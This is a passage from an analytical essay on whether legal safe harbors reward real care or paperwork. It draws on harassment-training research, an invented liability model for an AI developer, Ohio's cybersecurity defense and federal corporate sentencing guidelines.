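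Dobbin and Kalev wrote in 2020 that about 40% of women say someone has sexually harassed them at work, and that this share has not changed since the 1980s. The comparison is loose because the federal surveys covered one workforce and a two-year window, while the recent figure has no stated period.

Complaint counts are even less reliable. Good training could raise them by teaching people what harassment is and where to report it, and a frightening workplace could lower them. The flat number of harassment complaints that Zhou cites is therefore weak evidence that training does little. Nearly a third of the roughly 90,000 charges the EEOC received in fiscal year 2015 alleged harassment of some kind, including harassment over race, age or disability, but that figure doesn't measure how many people were harassed.

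### What happened to women in management

Because of these problems, Dobbin and Kalev used an indirect measure. Harassment often drives women out of their jobs, so they reasoned that women's share of management should rise after a program that reduces harassment and fall after one that makes it worse.

In a 2002 telephone survey, 805 private employers reported when they had introduced each program, going back to 1971. The study combined this with the EEOC's annual census of large private workplaces, which gave the sex, race and ethnicity of each firm's managers. The average share of managers who were white women rose from 15% in 1971 to 26% in 2002. Over the same period, the share rose from 0.4% to 1.8% for Black women, from 0.1% to 1.1% for Hispanic women, and from 0.1% to 0.9% for Asian American women.

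For each program and each group of women, the statistical model has roughly this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = firm effect + b × program + controls + trends

p is the group's share of management jobs at one firm in one year, and "program" is 1 in the years after the firm adopted it and 0 before. The firm effect controls for anything about the firm that doesn't change over time, so b is estimated by comparing each firm with itself before and after adoption, allowing for trends in its state and industry. The controls include other personnel and diversity policies and the makeup of the workforce. When a group's share is small, a b of −0.15 means a fall of about 14%, for example from 1% of managers to 0.86%.

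Most firms adopted the three programs at different times, and only 18% of the yearly observations came from firms with all three, so Dobbin and Kalev could estimate each program's effect separately. They also split the observations into four equal groups by the share of managers who were women, and the results differed sharply between firms with low and high shares.

| Program | All firms | Women under 6.7% of managers | Women over 37.5% of managers |
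|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint procedure | Asian American women down, no significant change for others | Black women down 14%, Hispanic and Asian American women down 10% | White women down (weak evidence), Hispanic women up |
| Manager training | White, Black and Asian American women up | White women up 16% | Black, Hispanic and Asian American women up 14% to 16% |
| Employee training | White women down | No gains | White women down |

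The most encouraging gains followed manager training. Dobbin and Kalev estimated them, averaged over all firms, at more than 6% for white women, 5% for Black and Asian American women, and 2% for Hispanic women, though the last was not statistically significant in the 2019 analysis. White women gained in firms that started with few women managers, while the other three groups gained in firms that already had many.

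Complaint procedures had the worst results where men dominated management. The losses for Black and Hispanic women disappeared once women held more than 6.7% of management jobs, but those for Asian American women persisted until women held more than 37.5%. Employee training was followed by a fall of more than 5% in white women's share of management and no change for the other groups. Dobbin and Kalev also found that neither kind of training improved the results of complaint procedures.

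They explain the pattern in two steps. Women are more likely than men to believe a colleague who reports harassment and less likely to resent training, so programs should work better where more managers are women. That fits the results for Black, Hispanic and Asian American women. For white women, the largest group of women in management, they suggest that another effect outweighs this one at higher numbers. Men may feel threatened as the number of white women managers grows, and resist programs that seem to favor them. This second step is more speculative because the data don't measure how threatened men felt.

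The 2020 article's claim that these programs are "doing more harm than good" goes further than the 2019 results support. For complaint procedures, the only significant average loss was among Asian American women, and Hispanic women gained in the firms with the most women managers. Manager training, which many firms adopted partly to protect themselves, had favorable results.

### How far to trust the measure

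Women's share of management is a crude proxy for harassment, because women also leave or miss promotions over pay, family demands, other kinds of discrimination or better offers elsewhere. Training managers about harassment might raise that share without reducing harassment, by signaling that the company wants more women in senior jobs. Dobbin and Kalev checked for this by looking at diversity training for managers, which should send a similar signal, and found that it did not have the same effect. This makes the signaling explanation less likely, although firms that train managers about harassment may be more serious about women's careers in ways that no survey question measures.

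The timing of adoption could also bias the results. A firm might introduce a complaint procedure after a scandal, when women were already leaving. The analysis would then count losses caused by the scandal as an effect of the procedure, even if it compared the firm with its own past. Manager training could look more effective than it is if firms adopt it when a new chief executive decides to promote women. Because firms chose their own programs, the study cannot rule out either possibility.

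The measure also misses many of the people most at risk. A cashier or machine operator who quits because of a supervisor's behavior does not reduce the number of women managers, unless she would have become one. Percentages also make small changes look large. In a firm with 200 managers, two of them Black women, a 14% fall is less than a third of one person, so the estimates are averages across many firms and are of little use for judging any single one.

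Dobbin and Kalev estimated 48 effects, one for each combination of the three programs, four groups of women and four kinds of firm. Chance alone would make two or three look statistically significant. They found about a dozen significant effects, mostly in the directions they had predicted from earlier research, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It could still explain one or two of the stranger results.

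Most of the years in the study came before the defense existed, so it offers evidence on whether the kinds of program the Court rewarded are effective, but does not estimate the effect of the Court's decision to reward them. The data also end in 2002, before online training became widespread.

### What training does to the people who take it

Experiments on training mostly measure attitudes and knowledge, which researchers can test directly before and after a session. Conventional training lists forbidden conduct and explains the complaint process. In the studies that Dobbin and Kalev review, participants in this training get better at recognizing harassment and learn more about their employer's policy.

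The effects of training on men are less reassuring. In a 2001 study, Bingham and Scherer found that men who went through a program became less likely to see coercing a subordinate as harassment, less likely to say they would report it, and more likely to blame the victim. Women did not react this way. In two other experiments, men who already scored high on scales meant to identify likely harassers or rigid views of gender often scored higher after training. Dobbin and Kalev attribute this to the message that the men in the room are suspects. Such studies usually rely on questionnaires, often answered by students, so they don't show whether anyone's conduct at work became worse.

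Training that treats people as potential helpers has a better record. Bystander training teaches participants to notice trouble and step in, for example by interrupting a sexual joke or distracting a drunk couple about to leave a party together. A meta-analysis of campus studies found that the training increased participants' confidence, intention to intervene and reports of helping. One study found that the gains in confidence and intention lasted a year. Four months after a similar program at a US Army installation, soldiers who had taken it were more likely than others to report having stepped in to stop sexual assault or stalking.

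Dobbin and Kalev expected manager training to help because it resembles bystander training. But the evidence for bystander training comes from campuses and the military, and it relies on trainees' reports of their own behavior, when trainees know what answers the trainers hope for. The programs that worked were also several hours long and taught in person, whereas New York City's free model course covers bystander intervention and four other topics in 45 minutes.

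Feldblum and Lipnic (2016), the two EEOC commissioners who chaired its task force on harassment, reached a similar view in *Select Task Force on the Study of Harassment in the Workplace*. They wrote that much of the training of the previous 30 years "has not worked as a prevention tool" because it focused on avoiding liability. They thought training could reduce harassment if employers tailored it to the workplace and senior leaders supported it, and that well-trained supervisors could be an employer's best resource. They wrote in their own names, not for the task force's 16 members. Frank Dobbin was one of those members, so the report's agreement with his research is not entirely independent support.

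### Few victims report, and many who do pay for it

Complaint procedures help only if people use them, and most victims tell nobody in authority. In their EEOC report, Feldblum and Lipnic found that taking formal action was the least common response. People more often avoided the harasser, played down what had happened or tried to endure it. According to the report, victims kept quiet because they feared disbelief, inaction, blame or retaliation.

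Those fears have some basis. In one survey of federal workers, two-thirds of those who had complained about mistreatment reported retaliation, which could mean taunts, demotion, dismissal or assault. Formal complaints rarely led to the harasser's transfer or removal. Studies find that women who filed complaints ended up with worse careers and health than women who kept quiet. Some of that gap may exist because women who suffer the worst harassment are the most likely to complain, so the gap does not measure how much harm complaining does.

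Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, tested whether fear of dismissal keeps workers from reporting harassment. When jobs are scarce, losing one is worse, so the threat of dismissal should deter more people from complaining. People with weaker cases should drop out first, so the remaining complaints should be stronger. Dahl and Knepper found this pattern in charges filed with the EEOC, both when unemployment rose and when unemployment benefits fell sharply. They report that each additional percentage point of unemployment in a state's industry raised the share of charges that the EEOC found to have merit by 0.5% to 0.7%. The effect was larger in industries that employed more men.

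The effect is small, and the reasoning assumes that recessions change who complains rather than how badly harassers behave. If supervisors became more abusive when workers had fewer alternatives, the average charge would also get stronger. Under either explanation, workers are in a worse position when losing a job would hurt them most.

People report more when the procedure suits them. In 1973 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up an ombuds office, staffed by people outside the chain of command who hear complaints in confidence. By the early 1980s it was receiving 500 complaints a year. More than 90% of those who came wanted an informal, confidential process, and 75% worried that a formal complaint would bring reprisals or rejection. Most wanted the behavior to stop and did not ask for punishment. Dobbin and Kalev report that only 13% of US companies have such an office. An employer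 relying on the harassment defense has a reason to prefer a formal procedure, because a court can more easily see whether an employee used it.

### Stronger law and women's jobs

Using the same chance differences between judges, Chen and Sethi also found that after pro-plaintiff harassment rulings, women were more likely to have a job, worked longer hours and earned more relative to men. They compare the rise in women's share of employment to the gains the Equal Employment Opportunity Act brought Black workers. The effect was greatest in construction, which had the highest rate of harassment claims, making it more plausible that harassment law was responsible.

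They explain the gains with a theory in which workers who already have jobs harass newcomers to keep them out. If the law makes harassment costly for employers, the newcomers become more productive and firms hire more of them. The result counts against the worry that employers would hire fewer women to avoid lawsuits.

Chen and Sethi estimate that women who had been outside the workforce gained about six times as much from pro-plaintiff rulings as women already in it. Among people already earning wages, the gap between men and women in hours, earnings and management jobs widened after those rulings. New entrants probably account for some of this, because they often start in lower-paid positions and pull down women's average. *The Effects of Sexual Harassment Law on Gender Inequality* (Chen and Sethi 2009), an earlier version of the paper, reported a rise in women's share of management, so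 the finding on managers is not settled.

In the 2009 version, Chen and Sethi also found that the size of damages had no additional effect once they controlled for the number of rulings for plaintiffs. They suggested that people obey the law partly because they regard it as legitimate. According to Dobbin and Kelly's history, executives were instead responding to consultants who publicized each ruling and exaggerated the danger.

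These studies come closest to a causal test of harassment law, but they have important limits. Chen and Sethi wrote in 2009 that they did not need data on harassment because they were studying employment. Better jobs for women are consistent with less harassment, but a woman who believes she could win a lawsuit might take a job in an unpleasant workplace she would once have refused. And a ruling that makes it easier to sue increases the threat to employers, whereas a safe harbor is meant to reduce it for those who comply.

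### What a test of the defense would need

Neither Chen and Sethi nor Dobbin and Kalev measured the effect of the 1998 defense on harassment. The defense took effect nationwide on one day, when nearly every large employer already had a complaint procedure, so there is no obvious group of unaffected firms for comparison. A convincing study would have to find places where the rule differed and measure harassment there without relying on complaints.

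California and Illinois hold employers strictly liable for supervisors' harassment under their own statutes, while workers in many other states have little protection beyond the federal rule. To test whether stricter liability reduces harassment, a researcher could survey workers in similar jobs on both sides of a state border, asking about specific behavior as the federal surveys did. But states with stricter rules may also differ in politics, unions and industries, which could affect harassment rates too.

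New York's 2019 amendment looks more promising as a test, because on a known date it weakened the protection employers get when a worker doesn't complain. But the same amendment also made harassment easier to prove. The state's training requirement began at about the same time, following the #MeToo movement, and the pandemic soon sent many office workers home. Any of these changes could explain a rise in lawsuits or a fall in harassment. A study of the defense would have to separate employers' response to the weaker protection from their response to everything else.

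Employers could supply better data, but the defense gives them little reason to. In *Operating in an Empirical Vacuum* (2004), Lawton argued that courts were rewarding "file cabinet compliance", meaning a well-worded policy that employees had received. Under that standard, a firm gains little by keeping records of complaints, following up with the people who made them, or checking whether its procedure works. A survey that found widespread harassment could even hurt the firm, because it would be evidence that the firm knew. Lawton thought the rule was flawed from the start because it relied on formal reporting to prevent harassment, and victims seldom report formally.

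## When does a safe harbor reward real care, and when paperwork?

A safe harbor rewards real care when courts reject programs that exist only on paper often enough to make real care the cheaper way to qualify. The required rejection rate depends on the size of the possible harm, the cost of real care, and whether the firm could pay a judgment. Economists cannot separate these factors using court records and employer surveys, so they study them with simplified models.

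### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer plans to release an AI product that could do $100 million of harm to other people. With no precautions, the chance of that harm is 10%. Real care means testing thoroughly, fixing the faults found in testing, and delaying the release if the fixes take time. It costs $4 million and cuts the chance to 2%. A paper program consists of a policy, a training course and signed forms. It costs $0.5 million and cuts the chance to 9%, because the paperwork occasionally leads someone to notice a fault.

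Under strict liability the firm pays for any harm, while under the safe harbor it pays nothing if a court accepts its precautions as reasonable care. Suppose courts accept real care 95% of the time, never accept doing nothing, and accept the paper program with probability *a*. The firm's expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Precautions | Expected harm | Total under strict liability | Total under the safe harbor |
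|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Paper program | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 + 9 × (1 − *a*) |
| Real care | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.1 |

Under strict liability the firm takes real care, because that gives it the lowest total cost, $6 million. Real care is also best for society, and the Learned Hand test would require it, since $4 million of care removes $8 million of expected harm.

Under the safe harbor, real care costs $4 million plus a 5% chance of paying for the remaining $2 million of expected harm, or $4.1 million. The paper program is cheaper when:

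0.5 + 9 × (1 − *a*) < 4.1

9 × (1 − *a*) < 3.6

*a* > 60%

A developer that expects courts to accept paperwork two times in three will choose paperwork over real care, which raises expected harm from $2 million to $9 million. Even if courts accepted real care 95% of the time and paperwork only 61% of the time, the firm would still choose paperwork.

The general formula for the threshold is:

1 − (extra cost of real care + liability that remains after real care) ÷ expected harm under the paper program

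Changing one number at a time shows what moves it:

| Change to the example | Paper wins once courts accept it more than |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Harm is $200 million | 79% |
| Harm is $50 million | 21% |
| Real care costs $2 million | 82% |
| Real care costs $6 million | 38% |
| Courts accept real care only 70% of the time | 54% |

Firms are most tempted to substitute paperwork for real care when real care is expensive and the harm is moderate. Halving the chance that victims sue and win has the same effect on this choice as halving the harm. Heise and Sherwyn's 63% figure for employers with a good policy covers both careful and careless firms, so it is not the rate at which courts accept paperwork alone.

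### When the firm cannot pay

If the same developer had total assets of $30 million, a $100 million judgment would bankrupt it. Because it could not lose more than it has, it would treat the harm as a $30 million loss. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), the standard economic analysis of this problem, uses the example of a utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

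Under strict liability, doing nothing now costs the developer $3 million, the paper program $3.2 million and real care $4.6 million. Under the safe harbor, real care costs just over $4 million and doing nothing still costs $3 million, so the developer takes no real care under either rule. But the safe harbor makes the paper program worth buying if courts accept it more than about 7% of the time. If the developer buys it, the victims face almost the same risk as before and may not collect even the $30 million.

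Shavell found the problem milder under negligence than under strict liability, because proper care eliminates a firm's liability under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. In the example, the developer takes real care under strict liability once its assets exceed $50 million. If courts applied the safe harbor perfectly, $40 million would be enough. The safe harbor loses that advantage once courts accept paperwork alone more than about 21% of the time, and if they accept it half the time, the developer needs almost $80 million before it takes real care. Shavell's ranking also depends on treating care as effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses the ranking for care that costs money. Accounting for this in the example, by subtracting the cost of care from the developer's assets, moves the $50 million and $40 million thresholds by less than $1 million.

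*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) cites a study in which 35.7% of the organizations that federal courts convicted from 1984 to 1990 lacked the money to make good the harm they had done. Most convicted firms in those years were closely held companies, so the figure is weak evidence about large corporations. The biggest AI developers have far more than $30 million, but the worst harms that people fear from AI would exceed any company's assets.

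A firm can also avoid paying because nobody traces the harm to it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies come to light. If victims recovered in only a third of cases, even a rich developer would do nothing under strict liability, because its expected cost would be $3.3 million, compared with $4.7 million for real care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that limited assets and a reduced chance of paying affect care differently. For example, a firm with only $30 million gains nothing by shrinking a $100 million disaster to $50 million, since it would lose everything either way, but a firm with a one-in-three chance of paying in full would lower its expected payment.

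One remedy is compulsory insurance, which makes the firm pay for the whole risk through its premium. Shavell concluded in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) that it tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful the firm is, and to weaken care if they cannot. Insurers, like courts, have difficulty telling real care from paperwork, but they can inspect the firm before anything goes wrong.

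### The case from uncertainty

In the example, strict liability already leads the well-funded developer to take real care, so a safe harbor can at best match that result. The best arguments for safe harbors depend on factors the example leaves out.

Firms often do not know what a court will call reasonable. The usual reference is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) works through the mathematics with the example of a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or fitting better spark arresters, but it does not know how much risk a court will tolerate.

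Let x be the risk the railroad creates, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance that a court finds that much risk unreasonable. The railroad's expected liability is F(x) × L(x). If it reduces x slightly, society saves L′, the drop in expected harm. The railroad saves:

F × L′ + F′ × L

The term F × L′ is smaller than society's saving because the railroad might have escaped liability anyway, and this pushes the railroad toward too little care. The term F′ × L is a private gain that pushes it toward too much care. A safer railroad is less likely to lose in court, and winning spares it the entire bill, including the part for harm that even a careful railroad would have caused. The railroad overcomplies if F′ × L is greater than (1 − F) × L′, and undercomplies if it is smaller.

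Even if courts' errors are equally likely in either direction, firms may take too much or too little care. In one of Calfee and Craswell's cases, undercompliance is most likely when the best policy reduces the accident risk almost to zero. Risk aversion, which they leave out of their main model, strengthens the push toward overcompliance.

A safe harbor can keep the developer from spending money on overcompliance. Suppose there is no safe harbor, and juries applying ordinary negligence law accept real care only 70% of the time. Real care then costs the developer $4.6 million, including expected liability. Outside reviews would cost another $0.5 million without making the product safer, but they would raise the acceptance rate to 99%. The total would fall to $4.52 million, so the developer buys them. With a safe harbor that accepts real care 95% of the time, the total without the reviews is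 only $4.1 million, so the developer no longer buys them.

This benefit matters because most AI developers today face uncertain negligence law rather than strict liability. But the main model assumes that the court sees correctly what the firm did and that only the legal standard is uncertain. A safe harbor can make the standard clear, but that does not stop a paper program from misleading the court about the firm's conduct. The standard may also be set at the wrong level. In a survey of the theory, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) showed that if firms know the standard and it is too low, they will meet it and do no more. If a statute required only the contents of the paper program, every developer in the example would spend $0.5 million and leave $9 million of expected harm.

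Calfee and Craswell also propose remedies that need no safe harbor. If a firm that narrowly missed the standard paid only for the extra harm its shortfall caused, it would have no reason to overcomply, although it might still take too little care. A legislature could also raise or lower the nominal standard to offset the distortion.

### The case from self-monitoring

Arlen and Kraakman make a different argument, about firms whose employees do wrong in secret. A firm can discover such wrongs by recording calls, auditing accounts or following up rumors. These measures deter some employees, but they also produce evidence of the wrongs that happen anyway, and under strict liability the firm pays for those.

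In their numerical example, five employees commit a wrong if the firm does not monitor, and the government detects each wrong with a probability of one in five. If the firm monitors, only three employees do wrong, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. For a fine of F per detected wrong, the expected cost is:

Without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F

With monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring

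Under strict liability, the firm will not monitor, and raising the fine only makes monitoring less attractive. If the firm can escape liability by monitoring properly, and the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, then monitoring halves what it spends, so it monitors. Heise and Sherwyn's worry that strict liability discourages honest harassment investigations rests on the same reasoning.

A safe harbor can also make a firm's warnings believable. Brokers who know that their firm would be liable for anything it found on its own tapes may doubt that anyone listens to the tapes. They have more reason to believe that someone does if listening protects the firm from liability.

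The argument depends on the wrongs staying hidden unless the firm looks. A developer that reviews its chatbot's conversations for signs of harm is in roughly that position, because the review may turn up evidence that victims would never have found. If an AI system shuts down a hospital in full public view, monitoring adds much less to the developer's exposure. The argument also depends on how many wrongs monitoring deters and how much it raises detection. In another of their examples, monitoring deters three of the five wrongs and raises detection only to one in three. The firm's expected fines then fall by a third, so it might monitor even under strict liability, though less than society would want.

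Courts also have to recognize good monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman think they often can, since a judge can, for example, count a brokerage's tapes. They add that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. That is a fair point, but it applies only to monitoring. For measures that prevent wrongdoing without making detection more likely, such as screening new staff or changing how managers earn bonuses, they prefer strict liability in most cases, because the firm knows better than any court which measures will work. Many measures both prevent wrongdoing and make it easier to detect. For example, testing a model before release can catch a fault, and it also creates a record that the developer knew about the faults it left in.

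They therefore favor a mixed rule rather than a full safe harbor. Under this rule, a firm that monitors and reports properly pays a reduced but still substantial penalty, which gives it a reason to prevent harm as well as detect it.

Admati and her coauthors are more skeptical. In their model, shareholders design a manager's pay to maximize profit after fines, and misconduct is profitable despite the expected fines. Discounts for compliance programs or self-reporting make it more profitable. The wrongdoing may end sooner, but the firm may do more of it in the meantime, and total harm can rise. They disagree with Arlen and Kraakman largely about the size of the penalty. Admati and her coauthors assume that enforcement is too weak to deter misconduct, while Arlen and Kraakman's preferred rule sets even the reduced penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection, which is high enough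 to make misconduct unprofitable. If AI developers expect to pay for only a small part of the harm they cause, Admati's model applies better.

### How much risky activity

Even a safe harbor that courts applied perfectly would give firms too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains this by separating how carefully a firm does something from how much of it the firm does. Careful driving still causes some accidents, and more driving causes more of them. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take reasonable care aren't liable for the accidents they still cause, so they drive too much.

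Each release the developer makes with real care costs society $6 million, $4 million for the care and $2 million in remaining expected harm. Suppose a release would earn the developer $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer cancels it. Under the safe harbor, the developer pays $4.1 million, goes ahead and gains $0.9 million, while society loses $1 million. More generally, a firm under strict liability keeps adding releases until the next one is worth only the cost of care plus the remaining harm, while a firm under a perfect safe harbor continues until the next one is worth only the cost of care.

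This calculation assumes that the firm's earnings reflect the product's whole value. If the release were a medical system that helped many people who never paid for it, it could easily be worth more than $6 million to society, and the safe harbor would correct a mistake caused by strict liability. The argument is also weaker when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they will pay less for a dangerous product and the firm will bear the loss through a lower price. It is strongest when the victims are strangers or customers who underestimate the danger.

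Victims also have less reason to limit their own exposure if the firm compensates them in full. Shavell's survey concludes that strict liability is better when the injurer's level of activity is more important to control, and negligence when the victim's is. Shavell has since favored strict liability more firmly for dangerous activities. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018), he criticized American courts for reserving it for activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous.

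### Why effort drifts toward documents

The example treats real care and paperwork separately, but most firms would do some of each, and a safe harbor changes the mix. Shavell explains why in his survey. If a court cannot observe some part of a person's care, such as how often a driver checks the rearview mirror, it cannot include that part in the standard, so a negligence rule gives nobody a reason to do it. Strict liability still gives the driver a reason to check the mirror, because the driver pays for every accident regardless of what care the court can observe.

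Suppose the developer's $4 million of real care consists of $0.5 million of documents and $3.5 million of work that leaves little trace, such as an engineer spending a week investigating an odd test result, or a manager taking seriously a junior colleague who wants to delay the release. A court that judges only the documents will accept them 95% of the time whether or not the firm did the other work. That work then reduces the firm's expected liability by $0.35 million, from $0.45 million to $0.10 million. Under strict liability, the same work would reduce expected liability by $7 million.

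This matters even if nobody at the firm is cynical. When budgets are tight, a safety team can justify a training module by the legal protection it earns, but has a harder time justifying the engineer's week. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to have more trouble assessing human effort than equipment such as cameras and tape recorders, so a firm has a legal reason to prefer the equipment. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that American courts and agencies already judge a firm's care mainly by whether it has internal compliance structures. That is close to the worst case in the example, because a program that exists mainly on paper also has such structures.

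The drift is weaker if documents and safety go together. Some records are hard to produce without doing the work, and having to write down test results may lead a developer to read them. The drift is also weaker if the firm has other reasons to avoid accidents. If an accident would cost the developer $45 million in lost customers, whatever a court later decided, real care would cost it no more overall than paperwork, even if courts accepted both 95% of the time. With any larger loss, the firm would choose real care. Arlen and Kraakman accept that a duty to monitor can be enough when the market already makes a firm bear the full cost of its wrongs. For that to happen, customers have to learn about the harm, blame the right company and be able to switch to another one. A developer whose product does a little damage to each of a million strangers may lose very few customers.

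## What happened when other fields offered safe harbors?

Safe harbors outside harassment law have a mixed record. In environmental law, firms that reported their own violations in return for lower penalties later had fewer toxic releases, though the evidence is strong only for firms whose records were already clean. Doctors changed how they treated patients when the legal standard changed, but protecting doctors who follow clinical guidelines would have altered very few malpractice claims in Oregon. Federal judges have almost never cut a company's criminal fine for having a good compliance program. Ohio's protection for firms with sound cybersecurity dates only from 2018, and its effect on data breaches is hard to measure.

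### Cybersecurity: protection tied to published standards

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies an affirmative defense against negligence suits over data breaches. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written program of administrative, technical and physical safeguards that must "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework. Recognized frameworks include the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Hospitals and banks can rely on the federal security rules that already apply to them. The payment card industry's standard counts only in combination with another listed framework.

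Ohio gives firms one year to catch up after the publisher of a framework issues a final revision. This partly solves the tugboat problem, in which a safe harbor written in 1928 would have left out radios. Ohio's safe harbor can keep up with technology without new legislation, as long as the standard setters update their frameworks.

The required scale of the program depends on the firm's size, what it does, how sensitive its data is, what security tools cost and what it can afford. A dental practice therefore need not match a bank. This flexibility creates uncertainty, because nobody certifies a program in advance and the victim of a breach can dispute whether it conformed. A firm with a thorough manual and unpatched servers should not qualify for the safe harbor, since the statute requires it to follow its own program, but the outcome depends on how closely the court looks.

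The defense gives firms a modest benefit. It covers tort claims alleging that poor security led to a data breach, so a customer may still be able to sue for breach of contract. Because these are negligence claims, the statute mostly gives a careful firm certainty. The statute creates no new right to sue, so a firm that ignores it is no worse off than before.

Utah in 2021 and Iowa in 2023 adopted similar defenses. Connecticut's 2021 law bars only punitive damages, and it does not protect firms guilty of gross negligence or willful misconduct. Texas passed a similar law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Under the Connecticut and Texas laws, victims can still recover their full losses. Florida's legislature passed a broader bill in 2024 to shield companies that substantially complied with a recognized standard, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, saying it would encourage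 companies to do the minimum.

Breach reports, like harassment complaints, make it hard to tell whether these laws prevent the harm. Companies can report only the breaches they notice, and better security makes them notice more. Ohio's defense should also change large firms' behavior less than that of small local firms, because large firms hold data on people in many states and the defense applies only to claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts. A better test would compare security spending at small firms with local customers, before and after 2018, with spending at similar firms in states without such a law.

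Ohio's law shows that a legislature can keep a safe harbor current by pointing to standards that specialists revise. It leaves open who will check, before anything goes wrong, that firms meet those standards.

### Corporate crime: a discount that judges rarely give

In American criminal law, a good compliance program earns a convicted company a smaller fine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines federal judges use in sentencing, introduced this discount in November 1991, hoping to give companies a strong financial reason to police themselves.

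The fine depends on a base amount, which reflects how serious the crime was, and a culpability score, which starts at five. The score goes up if, for example, senior managers took part or the company obstructed the investigation. It falls by three points for an effective compliance program, and by five if the company reported the crime before the government began investigating, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility. For a base fine of $10 million, the ranges are:

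| Company's situation | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager took part, 5,000 or more employees, no program | 10 | $20 million to $40 million |
| No program and no cooperation | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective program, no cooperation | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
| No program, but reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

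The program cuts the fine by 60%, and self-reporting cuts it by at least 90%. An otherwise blameless company that reports itself reaches the bottom of the scale even without a program.

The conditions for the discount are much stricter than what courts have required of employers in harassment cases. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the company must train everyone from its directors down, give the people who run the program adequate resources and direct access to the board, and audit for crime. It must also assess its risks, let people report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation, and periodically evaluate whether the program works. Failing to prevent the crime at hand does not by itself disqualify the program, but a repeat of similar misconduct "creates doubt" about it. Wal-Mart would have had to overcome that doubt in *Hunt*, where it had already received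 two complaints about the same man.

Few companies have earned the discount. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) counts 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal years 1992 to 2021. Judges applied the fine formula to 2,421 of them and gave 11, or about 0.5%, credit for an effective program. None of the 11 had reported its own crime. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations* shows that no organization received the credit in fiscal 2024, and its *Sentenced Organizations* shows that one of 36 did in fiscal 2025.

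Nearly 90% of these organizations had no compliance program, so they could not get the credit. About 70% had fewer than 50 employees. Only 398 had a program, and even if judges applied the fine formula to only half of those, about one in 18 would have received the credit. That is far below the 60% acceptance rate at which paperwork became the cheaper choice in the invented example.

A company also usually loses the credit if its senior people were involved in the crime, and judges raised the score for involvement or tolerance in 58% of the cases under the fine formula. The bar was absolute until 2004, when the Sentencing Commission softened it for small organizations. In 2010 the Commission opened an exception to larger ones if their compliance staff report directly to the board.

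Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking a compliance program may contribute to companies being prosecuted. Their figures cannot settle this because they omit the share of similar small firms that had no program and were not prosecuted. The figures also miss the companies most likely to have good programs, because the Sentencing Commission's data cover only convicted organizations, and federal prosecutors may decline to charge such companies or agree to defer prosecution.

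### Prosecutors now do most of the judging

The Justice Department announced in 1999 that prosecutors would weigh a company's compliance program in deciding whether to charge it. The charging decision matters far more to most large companies than a discount at sentencing. Since 2017 the department has published guidance built around three questions: whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors consider the program both at the time of the crime and when they decide on charges, so a company can improve its position by repairing the program after it gets caught.

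By 2022 the department's Fraud Section had a specialized unit of prosecutors and former compliance lawyers to make these assessments. In May 2025 the Criminal Division went further and promised not to prosecute companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

Prosecutors can assess a compliance program better than a judge reading a policy on summary judgment, because they can demand internal records and interview the staff who were meant to run the program. But they negotiate in private and seldom publish their reasons for declining a case, so outsiders cannot tell how often they accept a program that exists mainly on paper. They have also paid uneven attention to compliance programs. The tire maker Bridgestone fixed prices for more than eight years and bribed foreign officials, yet its 2011 plea agreement required it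 to repair only its antibribery program. Some other governments doubt that compliance programs deserve any credit in price-fixing cases. As of 2014, the European Union did not reduce a cartel member's fine for its compliance efforts, though Britain, France and Canada might.

### Whether compliance programs reduce crime

Grilli and colleagues call the wide acceptance of the Sentencing Commission's criteria the Commission's most significant achievement in this field. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the health department's inspector general adopted versions of the criteria, and the guidelines helped create the job of ethics and compliance officer. This is evidence that compliance programs spread, as harassment policies did, but not that crime fell.

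In 2003, Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* reviewed the research on whether the kinds of program the guidelines recommend deter lawbreaking. She found only three large studies, and none found that the programs did. One, by the sociologist M. Cash Mathews, covered 485 corporations and the actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980. Codes of conduct and their enforcement mechanisms had little relationship to violations. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the firm's reputation had more violations, and Mathews wondered whether law-abiding executives felt less need to advertise their good conduct.

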